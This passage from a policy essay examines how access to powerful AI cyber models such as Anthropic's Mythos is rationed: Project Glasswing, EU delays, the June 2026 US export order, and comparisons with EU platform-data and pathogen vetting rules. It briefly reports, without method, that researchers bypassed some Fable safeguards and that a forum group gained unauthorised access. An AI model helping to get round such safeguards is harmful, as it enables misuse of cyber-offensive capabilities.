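Not every excluded bank complained. According to TechCentral, Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access but it was "right that access is limited for now". His view carries some weight because his bank would have gained from a wider release.

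Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. A briefing helps supervisors prepare and can reach everyone without using up a place in Project Glasswing, but it doesn't find the flaws in a particular bank's code.

ENISA had the longest recorded wait for access to Mythos. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for it to be given access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of the month, and Anthropic then offered access. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," an ENISA spokesperson said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic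 is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. A US export-control order interrupted the talks in June. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the launch. It could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release by OpenAI on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already released its model and no export order interrupted the sharing. But much of ENISA's wait came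 before the order, and Anthropic and the Commission needed weeks of meetings to reach an offer.

The delay encouraged Europeans to look for alternatives. The French bank BNP Paribas and the French AI developer Mistral began work on a European model for the same purpose. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for "structured access" to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

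China was less likely to be admitted. At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access, and the staff refused, according to a New York Times report summarised in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Chinese banks and power companies run much of the same software in which Mythos found flaws, so they benefit when the software's makers publish fixes, but they could not use the model on Chinese software.

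Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, told the New York Times that a company's power to restrict access on its own, with criteria that are "opaque and unappealable", should be a real concern. The June announcement partly addressed the opacity by giving a principle. But most organisations that Anthropic passed over still had no decision to appeal, because they had never been able to apply.

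### The White House objection

Anthropic wanted to expand Glasswing well before June. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg the same night. They write that officials told Anthropic they disagreed with the plan, and they do not mention a legal order.

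White House officials opposed wider access to Mythos for two reasons, according to a Journal report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. They worried that more users would mean more misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve new users without slowing the model down for the federal government. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

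These two worries call for different rules. If the danger is misuse, access should depend on how trustworthy and secure each of the 70 organisations is, and a larger data centre would not reduce the risk. This worry had some basis, since a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. If computing power is short, even a safe applicant may have to wait, and someone must decide who goes first. The officials put the US government first. Their own agencies already had a place in the queue, so they were hardly neutral judges of everyone else's need.

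Anthropic disputed the second reason. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was discussing further members with the government. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claim, and Anthropic was seeking investment at the time, so it had a reason to play down any shortage. Five weeks later it added 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. The announcement credits "close collaboration" with several groups, including the US government, but doesn't mention the objection or explain how the company overcame it.

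### A head start, and for how long

Anthropic defends the small first group mainly as a temporary measure. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving the defenders of essential infrastructure "a head start". In April the company told the New York Times that it was limiting access for safety and security reasons, and that some of the many organisations asking for the model might lack the expertise to evaluate it safely. It planned to release similar capabilities widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

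The argument is sound within limits. Each new member is another place from which somebody could steal access, and if defenders fix a flaw in May, attackers can't use it in December. But the strength of the argument depends on how soon other companies build comparable models. By June, Anthropic expected many of them to do so within six to 12 months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had similar capabilities and had gone to a larger group of trusted partners. Keeping a European bank out of Glasswing therefore did less to keep the capability scarce than it had in April. It also harmed the bank less, if the bank could get OpenAI's model.

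Limited capacity is a weaker part of the defence, given Anthropic's statement about computing power. But the company does describe a shortage of people to verify, report and repair the flaws that the model finds. Glasswing's members had found more than 23,000 by May, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic checked 1,752 that the model had rated high-severity or critical, and the rating was correct for 90.6% of them. Even at that rate, a volunteer who maintains a popular library has to sort through false alarms as well as repair real faults, and more members scanning the same library would add to that work. But a German bank that searches its own code uses its own engineers to fix it, so the shortage of volunteers is no reason to make the bank wait.

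Anthropic has since widened access in stages. On 9 June, a week after the expansion, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. In October, six months after Glasswing's launch, it merged the project with the Cyber Verification Program, which let organisations it had passed over apply for Mythos 5.1. The original members had spent those months searching their code.

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, Project Glasswing's 200 members were at most 0.1% of them. With so few admitted, the order of admission matters a great deal to those near the back of the queue, and a promise of eventual access helps them less the sooner attackers get a comparable model.

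## The June 2026 US order: nationality and a government-approved list

In April 2026, White House officials objected to Anthropic's plan to share Mythos more widely. In June, the Commerce Department used export law to decide who could have the company's newest models, first by nationality and, two weeks later, by employer.

### From a worldwide ban to a list of about 100

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals without a licence. He acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic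 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The US National Security Agency also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes his letter, which removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Quartz puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Project Glasswing had about 200 members by then. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American, so Glasswing's foreign members had to keep waiting.

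On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Not every Glasswing member regained access to Mythos immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government to restore access for the remaining American and foreign partners. Officials therefore still had some influence over admission after the licence requirement ended.

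### When using a model counts as an export

Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". If a Texas company shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could have used Fable without a licence.

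Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for something. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chip technology to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is a poor basis for an order that also barred Canadians, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign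 person.

Lawyers also dispute whether a user of a hosted model receives anything that export law controls. The user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Lutnick's letter defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the country "in any manner", and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds it unclear whether that includes remote use. Anthropic acted as though remote use was included, which was prudent for a company facing criminal penalties.

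Commerce could reply that users can copy a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code with a lot of effort. If the rule excludes object code despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

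The government has a better argument about particular answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a controlled cyber weapon might qualify, and the user does receive those. But most answers contain no such information, so a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights themselves. The order was therefore easiest to justify legally for Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might handle the weights, and hardest to justify for ordinary subscribers abroad.

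In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't reach that far. According to IAPS, a research institute, the House text appears broad enough to cover AI models. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only users under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Neither had become law by mid-November, when BIS claimed authority over remote use of AI chips anyway. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), BIS's rule uses yet another criterion, based on where a company is located, headquartered or owned.

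Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may have little left to decide.

### One engineer under two rules

The table applies Lutnick's two letters to two hypothetical Canadian siblings and some other people, assuming that using a model counts as an export. The sister is an engineer in Ohio, and her employer, a power company, is on the approved list. Her brother runs security for a hospital that isn't on the list. Both siblings have the same kind of temporary visa.

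| Person | Mythos 5 under the 12 June letter | Mythos 5 under the 26 June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer at the listed power company | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Her brother at the unlisted hospital | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese citizen on Anthropic's staff, with a work visa | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Chinese citizen with a green card, at the hospital | No licence needed | No licence needed, but Anthropic restored access only to the approved organisations |
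| American at the hospital | No licence needed | The same |

The engineer's passport, skills and job stayed the same between 12 and 26 June, but Commerce first required her to have individual permission and then dropped that requirement. If she left to join her brother at the hospital, she would need a licence again.

That would make sense if the employer's supervision makes her safe to admit, an assumption that also underlies Anthropic's preference for organisations. This explanation fits Lutnick's written statement that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards in place. But if supervision is what matters, nationality was a poor proxy for it on 12 June, because an American working alone at home has no supervisor either.

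Commerce more likely chose nationality because export law gave it power over foreigners. An American could have used the bypass as easily as a Canadian, and the letter, read literally, left more than 300 million Americans free to try it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials may therefore have wanted a complete shutdown, although the letter didn't require one.

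### Reasons to use nationality

Limits on legal authority are a legitimate, if convenient, reason to restrict access by nationality. An official who believes a model is dangerous needs a law that permits action, and no statute clearly allowed Commerce to stop a release to Americans. Courts can also punish Americans more easily than people in countries that refuse extradition, but that is an argument about location, because the police could arrest the Canadian engineer in Ohio as easily as the American at the next desk.

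Foreign governments can also pressure their citizens. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can threaten relatives at home. A researcher with no wish to harm anyone might hand over a password as a result. This is probably the best argument for considering nationality, because it doesn't assume the researcher means harm. But it applies to a few governments and hardly to Canada's. It also applies to some naturalised Americans with parents in Shanghai, whom the order did not restrict.

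Nationality is also easier to judge consistently, because two reviewers looking at a passport will agree about it, while they might disagree about whether a project is "beneficial". An employer could check the papers of 75 approved users in about a day, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people can't check everyone overnight, since an email address doesn't reveal its owner's citizenship. Business customers make the check harder still. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees may reach a model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents that pass on their requests.

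### What spy cases suggest

Public evidence on how often foreigners and Americans misuse AI models seems to be lacking, but researchers have studied espionage. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019, for foreign states or for commercial gain. Of these, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published the study, puts the annual chance that a native-born American spied and was found out at about 1 in 13.1 million. Another Cato article puts the chance for someone born in China at about 1 in 404,000.

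The second rate is about 32 times the first, so birthplace looks like a strong predictor, given that a fourfold difference counted as good in the invented example about security certificates. But the threshold formula depends on the rates themselves, and both are tiny. It admits people born in China unless one misuser does more than about 404,000 times as much harm as a legitimate user does good. For native-born Americans, the threshold is about 13.1 million times. A rule that separates the two groups makes sense only if the harm falls between those values.

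The real chances are surely higher among people with access to such models, because some spies never get caught and foreign agencies target engineers with valuable secrets more than they target schoolchildren, who are also in Nowrasteh's population. If the true rates for this group were 400 times the published ones, the range would fall to between roughly 1,000 and 33,000, much closer to the harm that some developers might have in mind. Defending a birthplace rule requires an estimate of that multiplier, which the espionage figures don't provide.

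They may also exaggerate the difference between the groups. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of charges under the Economic Espionage Act, finds that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may be innocent, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. If investigators look harder at people of Chinese descent, they will catch more of the guilty and wrongly accuse more of the innocent. According to the study, part of the disparity in charges may reflect a real difference in offending.

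Lutnick's order used citizenship and residence status rather than birthplace, which is stronger evidence. The State Department faced this problem in 2011, when it was revising the rules on exporting arms. One commenter cited three recent prosecutions as a reason to keep the existing nationality standard. The department replied that all three defendants were naturalised US citizens and would have failed its proposed test, which looked at a person's contacts (Federal Register, 2011).

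The arms-export regulations in the eCFR still contain that test. Certain recipients of US arms technology must screen their employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, such as regular travel to one, a home or business relationships there, or a salary from there. Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone. The evidence on motives somewhat supports this approach. A Defense Department study summarised by the Federation of American Scientists found that 65% of American spies were born in the United States, but that those who had offended since 1990 were more likely to have foreign ties. A contacts test takes longer than checking a passport and requires intrusive questions about family and friends. But it would let the Canadian engineer through and give a reviewer reason to stop an American on a foreign government's payroll.

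All of this evidence concerns spying, so it is relevant to an order that cited foreign military intelligence. But it can't show whether a Canadian is more likely than an American to use a model to extort money from a hospital.

### Unequal treatment and lost talent

Applicants can study for a certificate they lack, but they can do very little about their nationality, however good their record. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found the order absurd because, he said, the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China but wanted to keep Britain from using the best American models (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

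Commerce could have answered Ball by naming a few hostile states, as the Senate's bill does. That would have better matched the concern about military intelligence and spared most foreigners, but it would still have grouped exiled Chinese dissidents with officers of the service they had fled.

Rozenshtein points out that limiting access to the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He argues that, over time, such controls would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI would go home. These predictions are plausible, but the June order can't really test them, because Anthropic's foreign staff were cleared to use Mythos again after two weeks.

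### The reasons officials gave

Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials gave Anthropic their evidence orally. In public, Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also confirmed that other departments, which review licence applications, hadn't reviewed the order, and said that they weren't required to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

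Anthropic thought the order disproportionate. It wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. The company is right about the order. An emergency can justify acting before writing a full explanation, but Commerce still hadn't published its reasons when it approved the list two weeks later. Anthropic's own cyber programme doesn't fully meet the standard either, because refused applicants cannot appeal.

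Customers faced the same difficulty with the approved list. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", and Commerce published no criteria for joining it. The security chief at the Ohio hospital couldn't have found out whether officials had rejected the hospital or never considered it. The secrecy also made the government's motives harder to trust. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two sides were still in court. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Publishing the criteria would have helped officials show that they weren't retaliating against the company.

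### Reviewing OpenAI's customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the list for Mythos. At the administration's request, it limited the first release to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Unlike the programmes for reduced-safeguard access, this restriction applied to a model with its safeguards in place. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. Officials approved customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that it was unclear what criteria they used.

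Under this procedure, OpenAI first chose which customers' names to submit, and it had a commercial reason to favour its largest accounts. Officials then judged only those names. A small company that heard nothing couldn't tell whether OpenAI had left its name out or officials had rejected it, so it wouldn't have known where to complain.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". The government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, which limited OpenAI's freedom to refuse. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the president's executive order of 2 June. That order lets developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to a new model and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it before the public does.

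The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended in early July, after Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model, Axios reports. Since the government allowed general access once it was satisfied with the model, the customer review had mainly given it time for testing. Any short list of reasonably secure companies would have been enough for that, so officials had less need to rank customers by merit. The choice of companies still mattered to their competitors, because the 20 chosen got a head start of nearly two weeks with OpenAI's best model.

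In a letter dated 3 August and published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and which officials make these decisions. They also asked how the government will avoid cutting off foreign employees "who are determined not to present a national security risk". That would require assessing employees individually, which Lutnick did not do in either of his letters. The senators' question about notice, evidence and appeals refers to "affected companies", which could include the hospital in Ohio but not the Canadian who runs its security.

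## Admission rules written in public law: platform data and dangerous pathogens

The five senators who wrote to the Trump administration in August asked what standards officials used to approve AI customers, because nobody had published any. Applicants for some other kinds of sensitive access can read the standards in a statute. EU law lists the conditions under which researchers may see the internal data of large online platforms, and US law lists who may not handle dangerous pathogens. In both cases, a public authority makes the decision or can veto it.

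### Who may see a platform's internal data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. Researchers apply to the platform for public material in bulk, such as posts and likes. They apply to a national regulator for internal data, such as which posts each user saw or how users reacted to a test of a new feature. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base then decides whether to approve the request.

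According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the regulator "shall grant" the status of vetted researcher to applicants who meet every condition. There are seven:

- affiliation with a research organisation, such as a university or non-profit institute
- independence from commercial interests
- disclosure of the project's funding
- the ability to keep the data secure and protect personal information
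- a request for no more data, and for no longer, than the project needs
- a permitted purpose, which is to study "systemic risks" in the EU or what platforms do about them
- a commitment to publish the results free of charge

These conditions favour different people from those AI developers favour. A commercial motive doesn't disqualify a drug company from using GPT-Rosalind, but it would disqualify a firm that wanted platform data to develop a product. EU legislators wanted research that the public could read and that no company had an interest in shaping. They also accepted some exclusions. A freelance journalist investigating election fraud on TikTok can't qualify for the internal data, however good her record, because she doesn't belong to a research organisation.

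The purpose condition is broad, since systemic risks include illegal content and threats to elections, fundamental rights and children. It still excludes research that is interesting but unrelated to systemic risk. *Data Access for Researchers*, by CELE, an Argentine centre that studies free expression, argues that the condition narrows the range of possible research and will tempt applicants to stretch the meaning of "systemic risk". CELE worries that regulators might then use the stretched meaning when they enforce the act against platforms.

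### What happened to the first applicants

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications. A team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, told them they had failed five of the seven conditions.

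The researchers worked full-time at universities but hadn't proved their affiliation, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had also provided too little detail about their commercial independence, their security, their need for the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information. They apparently met the remaining conditions, on funding and purpose. The regulator seems to have accepted that their subject was appropriate and refused them for lack of proof.

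Regulators have to judge how much proof to demand. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, gives a simple declaration as an example of how researchers can show that they are independent of commercial interests. Either the team's declaration was inadequate or the regulator wanted more than a declaration.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They treated the application like a grant proposal, but now see it as a legal procedure and advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. Their advice is sensible, but a large university can follow it much more easily than a small institute. A public authority can therefore favour rich applicants too,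 even if it doesn't require an expensive certificate.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported that no researcher had yet obtained access. By 16 September, more than ten months after the portal opened, regulators had still approved none of the requests for internal data, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

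Part of the trouble is that so many decisions fall to one regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports that the Irish regulator is responsible for 15 of the 25 platforms and search engines then covered, because so many technology companies have their EU base in Ireland. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, as the Dutch team did, but its assessment doesn't bind the Irish one. Regulators have 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide and can take longer if they give reasons, so a researcher who spots a problem at the start of an election campaign probably won't get an answer until after the vote.

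### The same law with platforms deciding

Regulators are slow, but some platforms seem to do worse when they make the decision. For public data, each platform applies a shorter version of the conditions to its own applicants. Bruns reports in another post that X rejected about three quarters of its applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Their applicants may have differed somewhat, but a gap that wide suggests that the outcome depends heavily on who applies the conditions.

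The European Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for this and other breaches. X had turned down researchers who couldn't prove that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. According to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, the Commission replied that researchers needn't prove that flour, butter and eggs can make only one kind of cake. X had an interest in reading the rule strictly, since the research might embarrass it.

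The Commission also treated more than two months of processing by a platform as undue delay, although regulators get nearly four months to process requests for internal data. Internal data are more sensitive, which justifies some of the difference.

Applicants have also won in court. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that a Berlin court ordered X on 17 February to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data before Hungary's elections. The ruling confirmed that researchers have a right to such data and can sue where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to seek an urgent order, so the right is most useful to organisations with a lawyer ready.

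A fine and a lawsuit still haven't produced a reliable procedure for vetting researchers. In July the Commission accepted X's promise to rebuild its vetting so that it doesn't exclude eligible researchers "in error". Samuel (2026) points out in *X's Data Access Remedies* that neither X nor the Commission had disclosed what the new vetting would involve. An independent tracker of applications had recorded no cases of X granting a researcher direct access.

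A refusal by the Irish regulator is harder for a researcher to challenge than a refusal by X. She has to challenge the regulator's decision under Irish law, even if she works in Utrecht. Under the European Commission's rules, a platform that objects to an approved request can ask for changes and then for mediation, but a refused researcher can't ask for mediation. The Irish statute, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), requires written notice of the decision and provides that the regulator "may" approve someone who meets the conditions. EU law takes priority, so she could argue that the regulator must approve her if she meets them.

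Researchers who do get access are better protected against losing it than the Daybreak members OpenAI removed in August. The regulator can terminate access if a researcher stops meeting the conditions, as Mondaq notes, but Article 40 requires it to let the researcher respond to its findings first. OpenAI did not give those members a chance to respond.

OpenAI itself will soon have to answer requests under Article 40. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and Net.hr's *Komisija ChatGPT-ju, Redditu i Robloxu odredila status* (2026) puts the deadline for meeting the extra duties at the end of December. Researchers can then request internal data about ChatGPT. They probably could not get records of who applied for Daybreak or GPT-Rosalind, because they would have to connect those records to a systemic risk from the designated service.

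### Nine kinds of restricted person

US law controls select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government lists as severe threats, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register to hold them. Under the statute published by GovInfo, it may give access only to people with a "legitimate need". Toh and Jain use the same phrase for AI, and the laboratory still has to interpret it. But Congress also listed people who may not have access, whatever their need.

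Under section 175b of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a "restricted person" who knowingly possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison, with an exemption for authorised US government activity. A person is restricted if they fit any of the nine descriptions listed in the section.

| | Restricted person | What people might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A | Under indictment for a crime that carries more than one year in prison | An accusation counts as much as a conviction |
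| B | Convicted of such a crime in any court | Tax fraud counts as well as violence, with no time limit |
| C | A fugitive from justice | Little, if the charge is fair |
| D | An unlawful user of any controlled substance | Recreational cannabis counts even in states that allow it |
| E | An alien illegally or unlawfully in the United States | An expired visa is weak evidence of bad intent |
| F | "Adjudicated as a mental defective", or ever committed to a mental institution | Past illness counts as present danger |
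| G | A national of a country that the Secretary of State has found to support international terrorism repeatedly, unless a US permanent resident; or anyone acting for that country's government or officials, or under their direction or control | The part about nationality ignores conduct |
| H | Discharged from the US armed services under dishonourable conditions | Military courts have punished conduct, such as gay sex, that is now legal |
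| I | A member of a terrorist organisation as immigration law defines it, or anyone acting for it or under its direction or control | The definition can include armed groups fighting a dictatorship |

Most of these descriptions also appear in the federal law on who may not have guns, so Congress probably borrowed them instead of studying which scientists misuse pathogens. It passed the original list in October 2001, while investigators were still looking for whoever had posted anthrax to journalists and senators. That list barred cannabis users but not members of terrorist organisations, whom Congress added in 2004.

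The mental health category is probably the hardest to defend. A scientist whom a court committed at 19 for an eating disorder remains restricted at 50, and the section gives her no way to show she has recovered. An individual assessment by a psychiatrist would be easier to justify than a permanent ban, even if a supporter of the rule argued that anthrax can kill thousands of people and that reviewers are bad at predicting relapse.

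The nationality rule is much like the one in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order on Anthropic's models, including the exception for green card holders, but it covers far fewer countries. Which countries it covers also depends on diplomacy. President Biden moved to take Cuba off the terrorism list in January 2025, and President Trump reversed the decision within a week. A Cuban scientist's chances of qualifying while on a work visa could have risen and fallen that week without her doing anything.

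### The FBI check and the appeal

The laboratory decides who needs access and sends their names and details to the government. The FBI then carries out a security risk assessment, searching criminal, immigration and national security databases for anything that places a person in one of the nine categories. If it finds a match, the laboratory must deny access. The FBI also looks for people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorist crimes, involvement with violent groups or work for a foreign power. Officials have discretion over those cases. The statute requires a new check at least every five years, and current regulations require one every three.

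This procedure separates the judgment of need from the judgment of danger, which AI developers usually make together. The laboratory judges need because it knows the science. The FBI uses its databases to look for signs of danger, and it gains nothing from admitting a large customer.

A scientist who is refused access can ask the responsible department for a review within 180 days and can then go to court. The reviewers may consider evidence that she never sees. CustomsMobile's outline of the parallel law on agricultural pathogens includes this "ex parte" review and a procedure for giving a judge secret material, so the government can hear appeals while keeping its methods secret.

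An appeal can help a scientist whom the FBI has confused with somebody else, but it is little help to one whose record is accurate, because the reviewers can't abolish a category that Congress wrote.

The controls also cost money. Dias and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2010 that each published paper on anthrax or Ebola cost roughly two to five times as much after the laws of 2001 and 2002. The laws probably explain only part of this cost increase, because funding for the research also surged after the attacks and laboratories may have spent some of it on buildings and equipment. Dias and colleagues didn't find the collapse in scientific collaboration that critics had predicted.

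### Approved scientists and the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters that prompted the law killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them. He was a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland since 1980. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

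If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, nearly every credential discussed so far would have wrongly counted in his favour. He had a respected employer, decades of experience, publications and a beneficial purpose, since he worked on anthrax vaccines. He also helped the FBI analyse the letters. He must have passed an FBI risk assessment, because he continued to work with anthrax for years after the assessments began in 2003.

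The mental health category didn't exclude Ivins either. He sought psychiatric treatment while working with anthrax, but voluntary treatment doesn't normally count as commitment. The category does exclude people who were committed but recovered long ago. A panel of experts who later read Ivins's medical records concluded that they contained enough to disqualify him, if anyone had looked.

The panel knew whom it was examining and what investigators believed he had done. Screening everyone is much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 approved scientists would carry out an attack, and that a psychological assessment identifies 90% of such people but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Screening 10,000 scientists would flag about 500 harmless ones and still leave a one-in-ten chance of missing the attacker. Scientists might also stop seeing psychiatrists if they expected to lose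 their jobs over it, which would make everyone less safe.

Monitoring what people do after they are approved is more promising. Investigators later found records of Ivins spending unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were mailed. The records don't prove his guilt, but a supervisor could have asked about those hours at the time. Since 2013, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have had to assess each person's suitability and continue monitoring it. An AI developer that keeps its users' conversations has a much more detailed record than a door log, but it is useful only if a person or an automated system examines it in time.

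Vetting also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In 2015 the US Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had for years been shipping live anthrax spores to laboratories in the United States and abroad because its staff wrongly believed they had killed the spores. The staff meant no harm, so better background checks would not have prevented the shipments.

### Barring institutions by country

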